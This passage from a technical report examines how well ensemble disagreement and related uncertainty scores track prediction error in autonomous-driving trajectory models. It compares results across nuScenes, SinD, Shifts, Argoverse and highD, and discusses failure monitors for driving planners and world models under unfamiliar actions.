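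Mutual information also depends on the widths of the predicted distributions. Suppose two members' predictions are one metre apart. If each has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, mutual information is almost at its limit for two members, 0.69, but if each has a standard deviation of 5 metres, it is about 0.005. This dependence is reasonable when the members learned the widths themselves. But if a predictor returns only ten paths, the widths are estimated from only a few points, and the score depends partly on how the engineer fits the mixture.

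Distelzweig and colleagues use only endpoints, so they too miss differences earlier in the path. They note that an ensemble may need too much memory and computation for a car that has to react in real time. They suggest compressing the ensemble into a single network or letting the members differ only in their last layer.

### Five members at a T-junction

A car approaches a T-junction where it can turn left, ending at x = −20 metres, or right, ending at x = +20 metres. All five ensemble members predict the same two endpoints and differ only in the probabilities they assign to them. The next table compares three situations. The variance of the log-likelihood depends on the path, so it has two values. The entropies cover only the choice between left and right.

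| Situation | Members' probabilities for left | Endpoint variance (m²) | Variance of log-likelihood, left / right path | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 384 | 0.0004 / 0.0004 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| Confident in different turns | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 384 | 5.07 / 5.07 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
| Same favourite, different odds | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.07 / 1.16 | 0.492 | 0.110 |

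When all members are undecided, three of them rank left first by a tiny margin and two rank right first. The most probable endpoints are then −20, −20, −20, +20 and +20, with a mean of −4. Three lie 16 metres from the mean and two lie 24 metres from it, so the variance is (3 · 256 + 2 · 576)/5 = 384. The members agree almost perfectly that left and right are equally likely, so this variance is not a sign of ignorance. It is also unstable. If one more member's probability for left rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the variance would fall to 256, and if all five members ranked left first, it would be zero. Mutual information would stay close to zero in all three cases.

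When the members are confident in different turns, the endpoint variance is again 384, but this time the members disagree. Their average entropy is only 0.056 out of a total of 0.674, and the rest is mutual information. The endpoint variance cannot distinguish this junction from the one where every member is undecided. The entropy of the predicted positions cannot either if it is computed from the members' most probable paths, because those paths are the same in both situations.

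In the last situation, all members assign the left turn the highest probability, so the endpoint variance is zero. Yet two members put the chance of a right turn at 5% and the others put it at 45%, a difference that could matter a great deal to a cyclist on the right. Both scores that use the probabilities show this disagreement. Mutual information is 0.110, and the variance of the log-likelihood is much higher for the right turn than for the left.

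Mutual information gives the most sensible answers here, although, like any measure of disagreement, it cannot reveal an error that all members share.

### Whether ambiguity and ignorance separate in practice

In the invented example, average entropy and mutual information measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024) tests whether this also holds for trained networks. It compares 19 methods of estimating uncertainty in image classifiers on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including Deep Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, give several predictions for an image or a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into average entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, each method started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 50 more passes through the data.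 The researchers repeated the final training with five random seeds.

They then ranked the test images by average entropy and by mutual information. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Images that scored high on one term generally scored high on the other. A second formula for splitting the uncertainty, the Bregman decomposition, gave similar results.

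Even perfect measures of ambiguity and ignorance should correlate somewhat, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which gives networks less opportunity to learn about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and his co-authors used images that several people had labelled and treated disagreement among the labellers as the true ambiguity. Its rank correlation with the methods' estimates of ignorance was at most 0.45, which they take as the unavoidable part. This may be an underestimate, because a handful of labels per image gives a noisy measure of ambiguity, and noise lowers the correlation.

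They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The low correlation shows that the two scores need not rank these images similarly. But the Mahalanobis method had been tuned on damaged images of the same kind and severity as those in the detection test, and it lost its lead when the damage was more severe.

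Part of the high correlation may come from the way classifiers produce probabilities. Suppose training with different seeds raises or lowers a network's raw score for "left" by 0.4. A probability that would otherwise be 50% becomes about 60% or 40%, and the mutual information between two such networks is 0.020. If the probability would otherwise be 99%, the same change in score moves it only to 99.3% or 98.5%, and the mutual information is 0.0008. The same randomness in training therefore produces about 25 times as much measured disagreement on the ambiguous input. This would also fit Abe and colleagues' finding that members disagree more on shifted images largely because each member is less sure of them.

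The theoretically appropriate term was not always the most useful. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each method separated normal ImageNet images from damaged ones. Among the methods that can split their uncertainty, the best was a shallow ensemble, in which several output heads share one network. When they replaced its best-performing score with the one from the entropy formula, the ensemble did no better than an ordinary single network. For ambiguity, almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the disagreement among human labellers.

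### Replies to the benchmark

Before the benchmark, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori reported in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) that ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty better than dropout and two related methods. They tested the methods on a toy regression problem and photographs of facial expressions. Mucsányi and colleagues list their paper among those that judged the separation mainly from plots, without measuring it. This result and the benchmark's can both be right, since the best of four methods may still separate the two kinds poorly.

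De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro responded with *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which changes one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they reduce the amount of training data. The estimate of ignorance should rise with the error, but the estimate of ambiguity should not. In the other, they add wrong labels, so the estimate of ambiguity should rise with the error and the estimate of ignorance should not. They combine the deviations from these four expectations into a single number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. This number was consistently lower for the entropy split than for a method based on Gaussian logits, which places a normal distribution on each class's raw score.

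They also note that the benchmark used pretrained networks. This could matter because copies of one pretrained model may disagree too little, as some did in the tests by Saxena and colleagues. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that networks trained on little data are a different and interesting case.

The two studies test different things. Mutual information can rise on average when training data are scarce, as it should, even if the images with the most mutual information in a test set are largely those with the highest average entropy. The average rise helps an engineer decide whether to collect more recordings. To tell whether a particular junction is ambiguous or unfamiliar, however, a car needs the two scores to rank scenes differently, and the benchmark results give little reason to expect that.

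Another option is to estimate the two quantities with separate components, as Mucsányi and colleagues recommend. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this for classifiers, using ensemble variance for ignorance and a learned estimate for ambiguity. The ensemble variance correlated strongly with errors, while the ambiguity estimate was nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions. This separates the two scores, but the ambiguity result is a little surprising, since one would expect more mistakes on truly ambiguous inputs.

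These results come mainly from classification and may not carry over to predicted paths. Mucsányi and colleagues found that even between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ranking of methods changed substantially on nine of the 13 tasks. They restricted the benchmark to these two data sets because both have several human labels per image, which provide a measure of true ambiguity. A traffic recording, by contrast, contains only one future for each car, so checking whether a predicted 50–50 split at a junction matches how drivers behave there would require many recordings of nearly identical situations. Researchers can still calculate the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information for a trajectory ensemble, since this requires no labels.

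## How closely disagreement follows error on recorded driving data

Researchers have compared ensemble disagreement with measured error on several sets of traffic recordings. The relation ranges from almost none to close, partly because the tests measure disagreement and error in different ways.

### Three predictors on nuScenes

Distelzweig and colleagues tested several scores on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes with detailed maps. They built ensembles with three members from the published predictors LaPred, LAformer and PGP, all of which use the map's lanes. One ensemble combines one network of each type, and others use three separately trained copies of the same predictor or one network run three times with dropout. The next table gives the Pearson correlation of each score with minADE over five paths. A single network has no disagreement, so its total uncertainty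 is all ambiguity.

| Ensemble | minADE (m) | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity | Mutual information | Variance of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred, LAformer and PGP | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| PGP, three networks | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| LAformer, three networks | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| LaPred, three networks | 1.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
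| PGP, dropout | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LAformer, dropout | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| LaPred, dropout | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| PGP, one network | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | – | – |
| LAformer, one network | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 | – | – |
| LaPred, one network | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | – |

For the mixed ensemble, mutual information has a correlation of 0.28 with the error, so a linear fit explains about 8% of the variation in error (0.28 squared). If scores and errors had a joint normal distribution, then for two scenes picked at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Total uncertainty explains 14% of the variation, and the scene with more of it would have the larger error 62% of the time. Real errors are more skewed than a normal distribution, so the 59% and 62% figures are rough.

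In most of the ensembles, adding disagreement to ambiguity raised the correlation by 0.02 or less. Distelzweig and colleagues interpret this small gain as a sign that the two complement each other. LaPred was the exception, as its disagreement had a higher correlation than its ambiguity, both with separate networks (0.28 against 0.19) and with dropout (0.23 against 0.15). LaPred's own estimate of uncertainty was also the least informative of the three predictors, with a correlation of 0.15 for one network. Disagreement may therefore help most when the members' own uncertainty estimates are poor, though three predictors are too few to establish this.

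Separately trained networks did better than dropout on total uncertainty for all three predictors. For disagreement alone, their advantage was less consistent, since dropout did slightly better with LAformer (0.28 against 0.25).

Total uncertainty also correlated more strongly with error for every ensemble than for a single network of the same type. Some of this difference may come from the predicted paths rather than the uncertainty scores. The ensemble results use the five paths with the lowest expected minADE, while the single-network results use the five most probable paths. With LAformer, switching from a single network to dropout lowered minADE from 1.51 to 1.28 metres, so the two correlations concern quite different errors. For PGP, the uncertainty of a single network had a correlation of 0.27 with error, higher than the 0.23 for disagreement between three copies.

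In every ensemble, the variance of the log-likelihood correlated less with error than mutual information did. In the mixed ensemble, its correlation was 0.06, so it explained less than half a percent of the variation in error. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weak because the score is a heuristic. It may also be weak because a few very large values for very unlikely paths can dominate a Pearson correlation. A rank correlation would help distinguish these explanations.

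### Corrupted inputs

Distelzweig and colleagues then damaged the inputs in four ways. They reversed the past track of the car whose path the model had to predict, shuffled it, set half of every vehicle's history to zero, or deleted three quarters of the lanes from the map. They also combined some of these changes. The damaged inputs are more like data from a faulty perception system than data from a new city.

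Errors rose overall, but always less for the mixed ensemble than for the single predictors. The correlation between total uncertainty and error fell in most cases and rose in some, but it always stayed higher for the mixed ensemble than for the single predictors.

Mutual information in the mixed ensemble rose at the same time. For most corruptions, its median was above the upper quartile for normal inputs, so at least half of the damaged scenes had more disagreement than three quarters of the normal ones. The exception was the blanked history, where the median rose less. Ambiguity also rose, but it separated damaged from normal inputs less clearly. An engineer could therefore use disagreement to detect damaged inputs, but the uncertainty scores become a poorer guide to which predictions the damage has affected most.

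Mutual information had a higher correlation with error than the variance of the log-likelihood in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and corruption. In the mixed ensemble, its correlation was 406% higher on average. The percentage is large because the correlation for log-likelihood variance starts near zero. On normal inputs it is 0.06, so mutual information's correlation of 0.28 is 367% higher.

### Single paths at junctions

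The test is simpler when each ensemble member predicts only one path, because paths don't have to be matched between members. Shao and colleagues trained five copies of GRIP++ on SinD, which contains about 420 minutes of drone recordings from a junction with traffic lights in Tianjin. The networks received up to three seconds of past movement and predicted the next three. Their individual ADEs were between 0.402 and 0.408 metres, and averaging their paths lowered the ADE to 0.389 metres. Five dropout runs gave an ADE of 0.477 metres, possibly because training with dropout required a different loss.

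The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the five predicted positions and plotted retention curves for ADE and FDE. Sorting by disagreement came close to sorting by error on both training and test data, and separate networks did clearly better than dropout. They reported only the curves, without a correlation or an area under the curve, so one can't compare the results directly with those from nuScenes.

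Speed probably explains part of the close match. A car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in three seconds, so a 5% difference in predicted speed moves its endpoint by 2.25 metres. For a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second, the same difference moves it by 22.5 centimetres. Disagreement and error can therefore both be larger for the car, even if the networks' relative accuracy is the same for both road users. On SinD, disagreement and error had strong rank correlations with the road user's speed and acceleration. Their correlations with the number of other road users nearby, their distance and the risk of conflict with them were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.2.

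Shao and colleagues also trained random forests to predict error and disagreement from features of the scene. The most important feature for error was the road user's average acceleration during the three seconds after the prediction, while for disagreement it was current speed. The networks' input includes a car's current speed but not whether its driver is about to brake, which limits how closely their disagreement can follow the error.

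Speed is only part of the explanation. Error and disagreement were both higher for vehicles that ran a yellow or red light than for those that obeyed the signals. They were also higher for vehicles about to enter the junction, where several choices were open, than for vehicles following a lane before or after it. Both rose when the researchers tested on data from other junctions. In Tianjin, single networks trained elsewhere had errors 95% to 265% larger than one trained there.

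### How much of the possible improvement disagreement achieves

In their later tests of failure detection, Shao and colleagues put a number on the ranking. They took the area under the retention curve and compared it with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

improvement score = (area, random − area, uncertainty) / (area, random − area, best)

A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The retention curves for the five invented scenes at the start would give about 0.8.

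The first predictor was Shao and colleagues' version of GRIP++ with four manoeuvres. For the ADE of the members' average path, ordering by disagreement gave an area of 0.139, compared with 0.330 for a random order and 0.088 for the best order, so disagreement scored 0.79. The spread between paths for different manoeuvres, which represents ambiguity, scored 0.68. Shao and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty detects poor paths better than ambiguity does.

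However, this comparison favours disagreement, because the researchers computed both the error and the disagreement for the manoeuvre that the road user actually made. If the model predicted a left turn and the car went straight on, the test used the model's path for going straight on, so choosing the wrong manoeuvre added nothing to the error. Ambiguity about the manoeuvre is a far more useful signal when the error includes wrong choices of manoeuvre.

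Their manoeuvre classifier provides such a case, and here disagreement did worst. Mutual information, the measure of disagreement, detected misclassified manoeuvres with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.903 for the members' average entropy, 0.911 for total entropy and 0.918 for the top probability of the combined prediction. For single networks, entropy had an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.871, so disagreement between five networks was about as useful as the entropy of one. That comparison is inexact, though, because each score was tested on its own classifier's mistakes, and the ensemble's mistakes were not exactly those of a single network.

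The researchers also tested the networks from Tianjin at junctions in Bulgaria and the United States. The improvement score for paths fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73 in Bulgaria and 0.71 in the United States. Average mutual information for the manoeuvres rose from 0.068 to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the United States. Total entropy was a less consistent sign of a new place, since it fell from 0.318 to 0.299 in Bulgaria but rose to 0.429 in the United States. Mutual information's AUROC for misclassified manoeuvres hardly changed in Bulgaria (0.863) but fell to 0.752 in the United States.

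Results also depended heavily on the predictor. On nuScenes, disagreement between the five members' most probable paths scored 0.84 with Trajectron++ but only 0.39 with PGP. In both cases, the error was the average ADE of those paths, with a mean of 0.80 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.12 metres for PGP, so PGP's clustering of paths may not be the only reason for its lower score.

### Better ranking or smaller errors

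*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) compares an ensemble with several alternatives on Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 recorded 11-second scenarios. All the methods are based on HiVT, which predicts several paths with a spread around each point. The alternatives include this spread itself, an extra network trained on recordings with known outcomes to predict HiVT's error, and an evidential network, which estimates the uncertainty of its own predicted means and variances in a single run.

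R-AUC also depends on the size of the errors, so the two ratio columns below divide it by the average error to partly remove this effect.

| Method | minADE (m) | R-AUC for minADE | Ratio | Weighted ADE (m) | R-AUC for weighted ADE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT's own spread | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2.91 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Learned error prediction | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 2.91 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
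| Dropout | 1.06 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.44 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Deep Ensemble | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 3.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Evidential network | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 2.87 | 1.09 | 0.38 |

The evidential network had the lowest R-AUC for minADE, but it also had the lowest minADE, and its ratio of R-AUC to minADE is the highest of the five. The ensemble had a lower R-AUC than plain HiVT (0.34 against 0.37), again because its errors were smaller. All five ratios lie between 0.35 and 0.39. If rejected predictions count as having no error, as in the original definition by Malinin and colleagues, rejecting predictions in random order would give a ratio of 0.50. All five methods would then rank errors better than chance, by similar margins. The ratio corrects only roughly for the size of the errors, because its lowest possible value also depends on how they are distributed.

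The ensemble's uncertainty was the variance of the aggregated predictions, which measures disagreement only if it compares corresponding paths. The dropout runs and the ensemble each produced 30 candidate paths, which would have given them an unfair advantage on minADE, so Marvi and colleagues clustered the candidates and used each cluster's average. On the older Argoverse 1 data, R-AUC for minADE was nearly the same for every method, between 0.23 and 0.25.

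The evidential network's main advantage was speed. It took 5.6 milliseconds per prediction, almost nine times less than the methods that need several runs.

### Highway driving

Highways have no junctions, so a model has fewer distinct choices to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* extends X-TRACK, a network that predicts a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate and calculates its positions from the laws of motion. The data come from highD, which contains drone recordings from six places on German highways. The test set has 2,747 scenarios, each with three seconds of history and five seconds to predict.

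The Pearson correlation between uncertainty and the ADE of the average path was 0.33 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.34 for one network run 20 times with dropout. In both cases, uncertainty accounts for 11% to 12% of the variation in error. The correlation for a recent diffusion model on the same task was only 0.05.

The score was the total variance of the predicted positions, averaged over the five seconds. Most of this variance came from the ambiguity that each network had learned to predict, so the similar correlations don't show that disagreement between dropout runs is as informative as disagreement between separate networks. The ensemble made better predictions, with an ADE of 0.44 metres compared with 0.54 for dropout.

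### The results side by side

In this table, r is the Pearson correlation and IS is the improvement score.

| Source | Data and predictor | Members | Score | What the score measures | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues | nuScenes; LaPred, LAformer, PGP | 3 | Mutual information | Disagreement | minADE, 5 paths | r = 0.28 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Same | 3 | Variance of log-likelihood | Disagreement | minADE, 5 paths | r = 0.06 |
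| Distelzweig and colleagues | Same | 3 | Total entropy | Total uncertainty | minADE, 5 paths | r = 0.38 |
| Shao and colleagues | SinD; GRIP++ | 5 | Entropy of positions | Disagreement | ADE and FDE of average path | Close match, curves only |
| Shao and colleagues | SinD; GRIP++ with manoeuvres | 5 | Entropy of positions for the true manoeuvre | Disagreement, but needs a label | ADE of average path | IS = 0.79 |
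| Shao and colleagues | nuScenes; Trajectron++ | 5 | Entropy of most probable paths | Disagreement | Average ADE of these paths | IS = 0.84 |
| Shao and colleagues | nuScenes; Trajectron++ | 5 | Entropy of all paths | Total uncertainty | minADE, all paths | IS = 0.68 |
| Shao and colleagues | nuScenes; PGP | 5 | Entropy of most probable paths | Disagreement | Average ADE of these paths | IS = 0.39 |
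| Shao and colleagues | nuScenes; PGP | 5 | Entropy of all paths | Total uncertainty | minADE, all paths | IS = 0.23 |
| Marvi and colleagues | Argoverse 2; HiVT | Several, 30 paths in all | Variance of predictions | Depends on how paths are pooled | minADE; weighted ADE | R-AUC = 0.34; 1.19 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* | highD; X-TRACK | 5 (or 20 dropout runs) | Total variance of positions | Total uncertainty | ADE of average path | r = 0.33 (dropout: 0.34) |

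The different types of result can't be compared directly, because an improvement score of 0.79 does not mean the same thing as a correlation of 0.79, and R-AUC has no fixed scale. Even within a single type, the values vary widely.

### Why the results differ

The correlation with error depends heavily on the choice of score. In the mixed nuScenes ensemble, correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.38 across scores, even though the members, scenes and errors were the same. Mutual information has an upper limit, unlike the entropy of predicted positions. This limit is a particular disadvantage in a Pearson test, because the error in metres can keep growing after the score has stopped rising.

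The improvement score also depends on which error is used. Shao and colleagues compared the average spread of paths within each Trajectron++ member with two errors, and the score was 0.78 for minADE and 0.92 for the average error of all paths. The second score is higher partly because, if ten paths fan out widely, most of them must end far from the true position, wherever that is.

The ambiguity decomposition shows that the ensemble members' average squared error is never smaller than their disagreement. A test that uses the members' average error, such as the one that gave 0.84 for Trajectron++, therefore builds in some of the match between disagreement and error. For GRIP++ with manoeuvres, the score was 0.81 for the members' average error, 0.79 for the error of their average path and 0.73 for the error of the best member. These differences are modest but in the expected direction.

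Evidence on whether diverse members help is mixed. On normal nuScenes inputs, the mutual information of an ensemble of three different predictors had a correlation of 0.28 with error, no higher than that of three copies of LaPred. The mixed ensemble's advantage appeared mainly on corrupted inputs. For X-TRACK, slightly varying the members' architectures reduced the ensemble's ADE from 0.65 to 0.58 metres in a test without learned ambiguity, and raised the share of true positions inside the nominal 95% regions from 25% to 42%. This suggests that identical networks disagreed too little. But some of the varied networks were also larger, so the variation may not be the only cause, and the test didn't measure how well disagreement ranks predictions by error.

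Chance limits how closely any uncertainty score can correlate with error. Suppose that in half of all scenes the true final position scatters normally around the prediction, with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, and that in the other half the standard deviation is three metres. Even a perfect score, which always told the two halves apart, would have a correlation of only 0.65 with the final displacement error, because the true position in a hard scene sometimes lands closer to the prediction than it does in an easy one.

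The calculation goes as follows. For a standard deviation σ, the distance from the prediction has a mean of about 1.25σ and a variance of about 0.43σ². The variance of the mean distances across scenes is then 1.57. The average variance within scenes is 0.43 · (1² + 3²)/2 = 2.15. The score can account only for the first part:

r² = 1.57 / (1.57 + 2.15) = 0.42, so r = 0.65

A correlation of 0.28 is therefore less poor than it seems when compared with 1. It is unclear how much less, because the highest achievable correlation on nuScenes can't be determined from recordings that each contain only one outcome.

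### Easy and hard scenes in one test

A score can also look better than it is if a test combines easy scenes with hard ones. Suppose 800 cars drive straight on and 200 turn, and the model fails on 40 of the cars going straight and 100 of those turning. A score with one high value for every turn and one low value for every other car doesn't separate failures from successes within either group, so its AUROC is 0.50 in each. Over all 1,000 cars, its AUROC is 0.80, because 71% of the failures are turns and 88% of the successful predictions are for cars going straight.

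Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found this effect with VAD, a planner that plans the car's own path from camera images. Their monitors are small classifiers trained on frames with known failures, not ensembles, and by disagreement they mean the difference between the planner's path and the human driver's. The pooling problem applies to ensemble disagreement in the same way.

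In one test, a plan failed if its final heading differed from the driver's by more than 10 degrees. A monitor that used the planned path, the driving command and measurements of the car's state, such as its speed, had an AUROC of 0.922. A monitor that received only the command, such as to turn left, still reached 0.795. All monitors were close to chance on strongly curved paths, where most of these failures occurred. The high overall values therefore came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving.

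The problem was milder for sideways errors of more than one metre, which occurred in 25% of frames on nearly straight paths and 53% on strongly curved ones. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.909 overall but only about 0.70 on strongly curved paths.

Pooling may also have made disagreement look like a better signal of error on SinD, where many vehicles and pedestrians were waiting for a green light. All five members can easily predict that a stationary car will stay where it is for three seconds, so disagreement and error are both usually close to zero. A score that ranks moving cars above stationary ones is of little use to an engineer who wants to rank the moving cars against each other. She would need a separate result for each speed range and manoeuvre.

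How well a monitor works also depends on the kind of failure. In the VAD data, the planned position after three seconds was more than a metre too far ahead or behind in 79% of frames, but more than a metre too far to the side in only 32%. Differences in speed or timing were much more common than differences in direction, and ADE combines the two. Advani and colleagues also tested their monitors on frames in which the planned path passed within a metre of another road user. The AUROC was only about 0.70, compared with up to 0.924 for detecting plans that averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path. A score that predicts ADE well may therefore be much less useful for predicting dangerous plans.

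Results for VAD suggest a stricter test for any new warning signal, which is to add it to the information the system already has and measure the gain. VAD's internal planning features predicted large ADE with an AUROC of 0.868, which looks good by itself. But the car's state, the command and the planned path reached 0.924 without those features, and adding them lowered this slightly, to 0.917. For disagreement, the natural comparison would be a monitor that uses current speed, recent acceleration and the predicted path. Disagreement could be worth having even if it did slightly worse than this monitor, because it doesn't need recordings with known outcomes for training. None of the studies in the comparison table measured how much disagreement adds to these simpler signals.

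## Unfamiliar inputs and the size of the disagreement

Most of the correlations in the previous section come from recordings much like the training data, so they don't show whether disagreement still ranks errors in a new city or in snow. When Distelzweig and colleagues damaged the nuScenes inputs, disagreement rose, but uncertainty usually correlated less strongly with error. A correlation also doesn't show whether disagreement is the right size, which matters if a car uses it to decide how much distance to keep.

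### The Shifts vehicle benchmark

The vehicle part of *Shifts* tests networks on real changes of place and weather. Malinin and colleagues trained on 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain, sleet or snow. The familiar part of their evaluation set has another 26,865 such scenes. The shifted part has 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, in any weather. The recordings cover three seasons, but the researchers didn't split the scenes by season, so the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect. The scenes are harder than those in ordinary driving because the researchers favoured ones on which Yandex's own prediction system made mistakes.

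The ensembles have up to five members, and the uncertainty score for a car comes from four steps.

1. Each member generates ten paths.
2. Every member calculates the log-likelihood of all 50 paths, and the ensemble averages the five values for each path.
3. The ensemble keeps the five paths with the highest averages.
4. The score is the mean of these five averages, with the sign reversed.

The score rises when members predict different paths, because each assigns a low likelihood to the others' paths. It also rises when all members predict the same wide range of paths, so it is closer to a measure of total uncertainty than of disagreement. The next table shows the results for five-member ensembles on the evaluation set. The AUROC measures how well the score separates shifted cases from familiar ones.

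| Ensemble | minADE, familiar (m) | minADE, shifted (m) | Weighted ADE, familiar (m) | Weighted ADE, shifted (m) | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.52 |
| Deep Imitative Models | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.51 |

Errors were 23% to 31% higher on shifted data, but the score detected the shift hardly better than chance.

It ranked errors much better. Over the whole evaluation set, the R-AUC for the weighted ADE was 0.258 metres for behavioural cloning and 0.411 for the Deep Imitative Models. Dividing these by the average errors gives ratios of 0.24 and 0.28, compared with 0.50 for a random order. But a single behavioural-cloning network already had a ratio of 0.25, so the ranking came mostly from the network's own likelihoods, and comparing members added little.

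The development set includes both familiar scenes and shifted ones, which come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. With the likelihood-based error cNLL, the behavioural-cloning ensemble had a ratio of 0.16 on familiar scenes and 0.11 on shifted ones. For the Deep Imitative Models, the ratios were 0.26 and 0.21. There is no sign here that the ranking got worse on shifted scenes, but the lower ratios don't prove that it got better, because cNLL grows with the square of the distance, and a few huge errors can lower the ratio if the score ranks them near the top.

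Malinin and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, so that disagreement between members counts against a path. For five behavioural-cloning networks, this made the R-AUC for cNLL slightly worse on familiar development scenes, where it rose from 9.07 to 9.68, and hardly changed it on shifted ones, where it fell from 10.47 to 10.38.

A score can rank errors well and still miss the shift if errors differ more between manoeuvres than between cities. A car waiting at a red light in Tel Aviv is easier to predict than one turning in Moscow. In the evaluation recordings, 433,576 vehicles have the tag "stationary", while only 25,820 have the tag for moving left. The researchers suggest that high ambiguity in all the data may hide the shift. Disagreement alone might have detected it better, as it did in their weather test, but the vehicle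 test didn't use such a score. (The next section covers a shift detector that uses the variance of the log-likelihood.)

### Training uncertainty to follow error

Instead of hoping that uncertainty will follow error, one can train a network to make it do so. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, did this with the two kinds of network from *Shifts*. They use one threshold for the ADE and another for the network's certainty, which is the log-likelihood of its path. Each prediction is then accurate or inaccurate, and certain or uncertain. The network should be certain when it is accurate and uncertain when it is inaccurate, so the additional loss is

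loss = −ln [ (accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all predictions ]

Suppose 60 out of 100 predictions are accurate and certain, 20 are inaccurate and uncertain, and the other 20 are mismatched. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and it would be zero without the mismatches. Training can't use these counts directly, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves them unchanged. Kose and colleagues therefore let each prediction contribute an amount that varies smoothly with its error and certainty. They multiply the resulting loss by a chosen factor and add it to the usual likelihood loss.

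The method reduced ADE by 1.69% and 4.69% on the two baselines, and increased the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error by 17.22% and 19.13%. The researchers call the higher correlation better calibration, but in this report's terms it is better ranking.

The method needs labels during training, because the loss compares each prediction with the path the car took. The trained network then computes its score without labels. But it can learn only from errors that occur in the training recordings. A network trained on recordings from Moscow without precipitation has no errors in snow to learn from, so the loss doesn't train it to be uncertain there.

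### World models under random actions

A stronger test of unfamiliar inputs comes from simulated robots. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied world models, which predict how a scene will change in response to actions so that a planner can try out the actions in advance. One experiment used five PreJEPA predictors, trained from different random seeds on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They predict features, the numbers that a fixed image network called DINOv2 uses to describe each image, rather than the images themselves.

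When the robot acted as it would to perform its task, which is close to the training behaviour, disagreement between the five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080. Vakalis calls this result inconclusive because the interval includes zero, but the interval is narrow enough that anything stronger than a very weak relation is unlikely. In a follow-up, disagreement ranked the errors less accurately when either the starting situations or the actions were less familiar.

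These correlations measure how well disagreement ranks errors within each group. They don't show whether disagreement was higher overall under random actions, which a shift detector would need. An engineer could use such a detector to switch the model off, even if disagreement didn't identify the worst of the unfamiliar predictions.

The ranking can fail when the members extrapolate alike. Suppose five networks have learned from cars driving at up to 15 metres per second, and their outputs level off beyond that speed. They all predict that a faster car will travel about 45 metres in three seconds, give or take half a metre. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres, and at 30 it travels 90. The error triples from 15 to 45 metres while the disagreement stays at half a metre. The different starting weights matter little here because the shared architecture and training data determine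 how the networks extrapolate.

The five PreJEPA predictors share even more, since they all depend on DINOv2. If its features leave out something about an unusual posture, no predictor can recover it. Vakalis also found that the predicted outcomes of different actions lay closer together than the real outcomes and moved towards the training data. Predictors that all drift back to familiar situations could agree there while the robot ends up somewhere else. This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments didn't establish a cause. Vakalis cites Berger and colleagues (2026), who found that disagreement in another type of world model could fall while the physical error grew.

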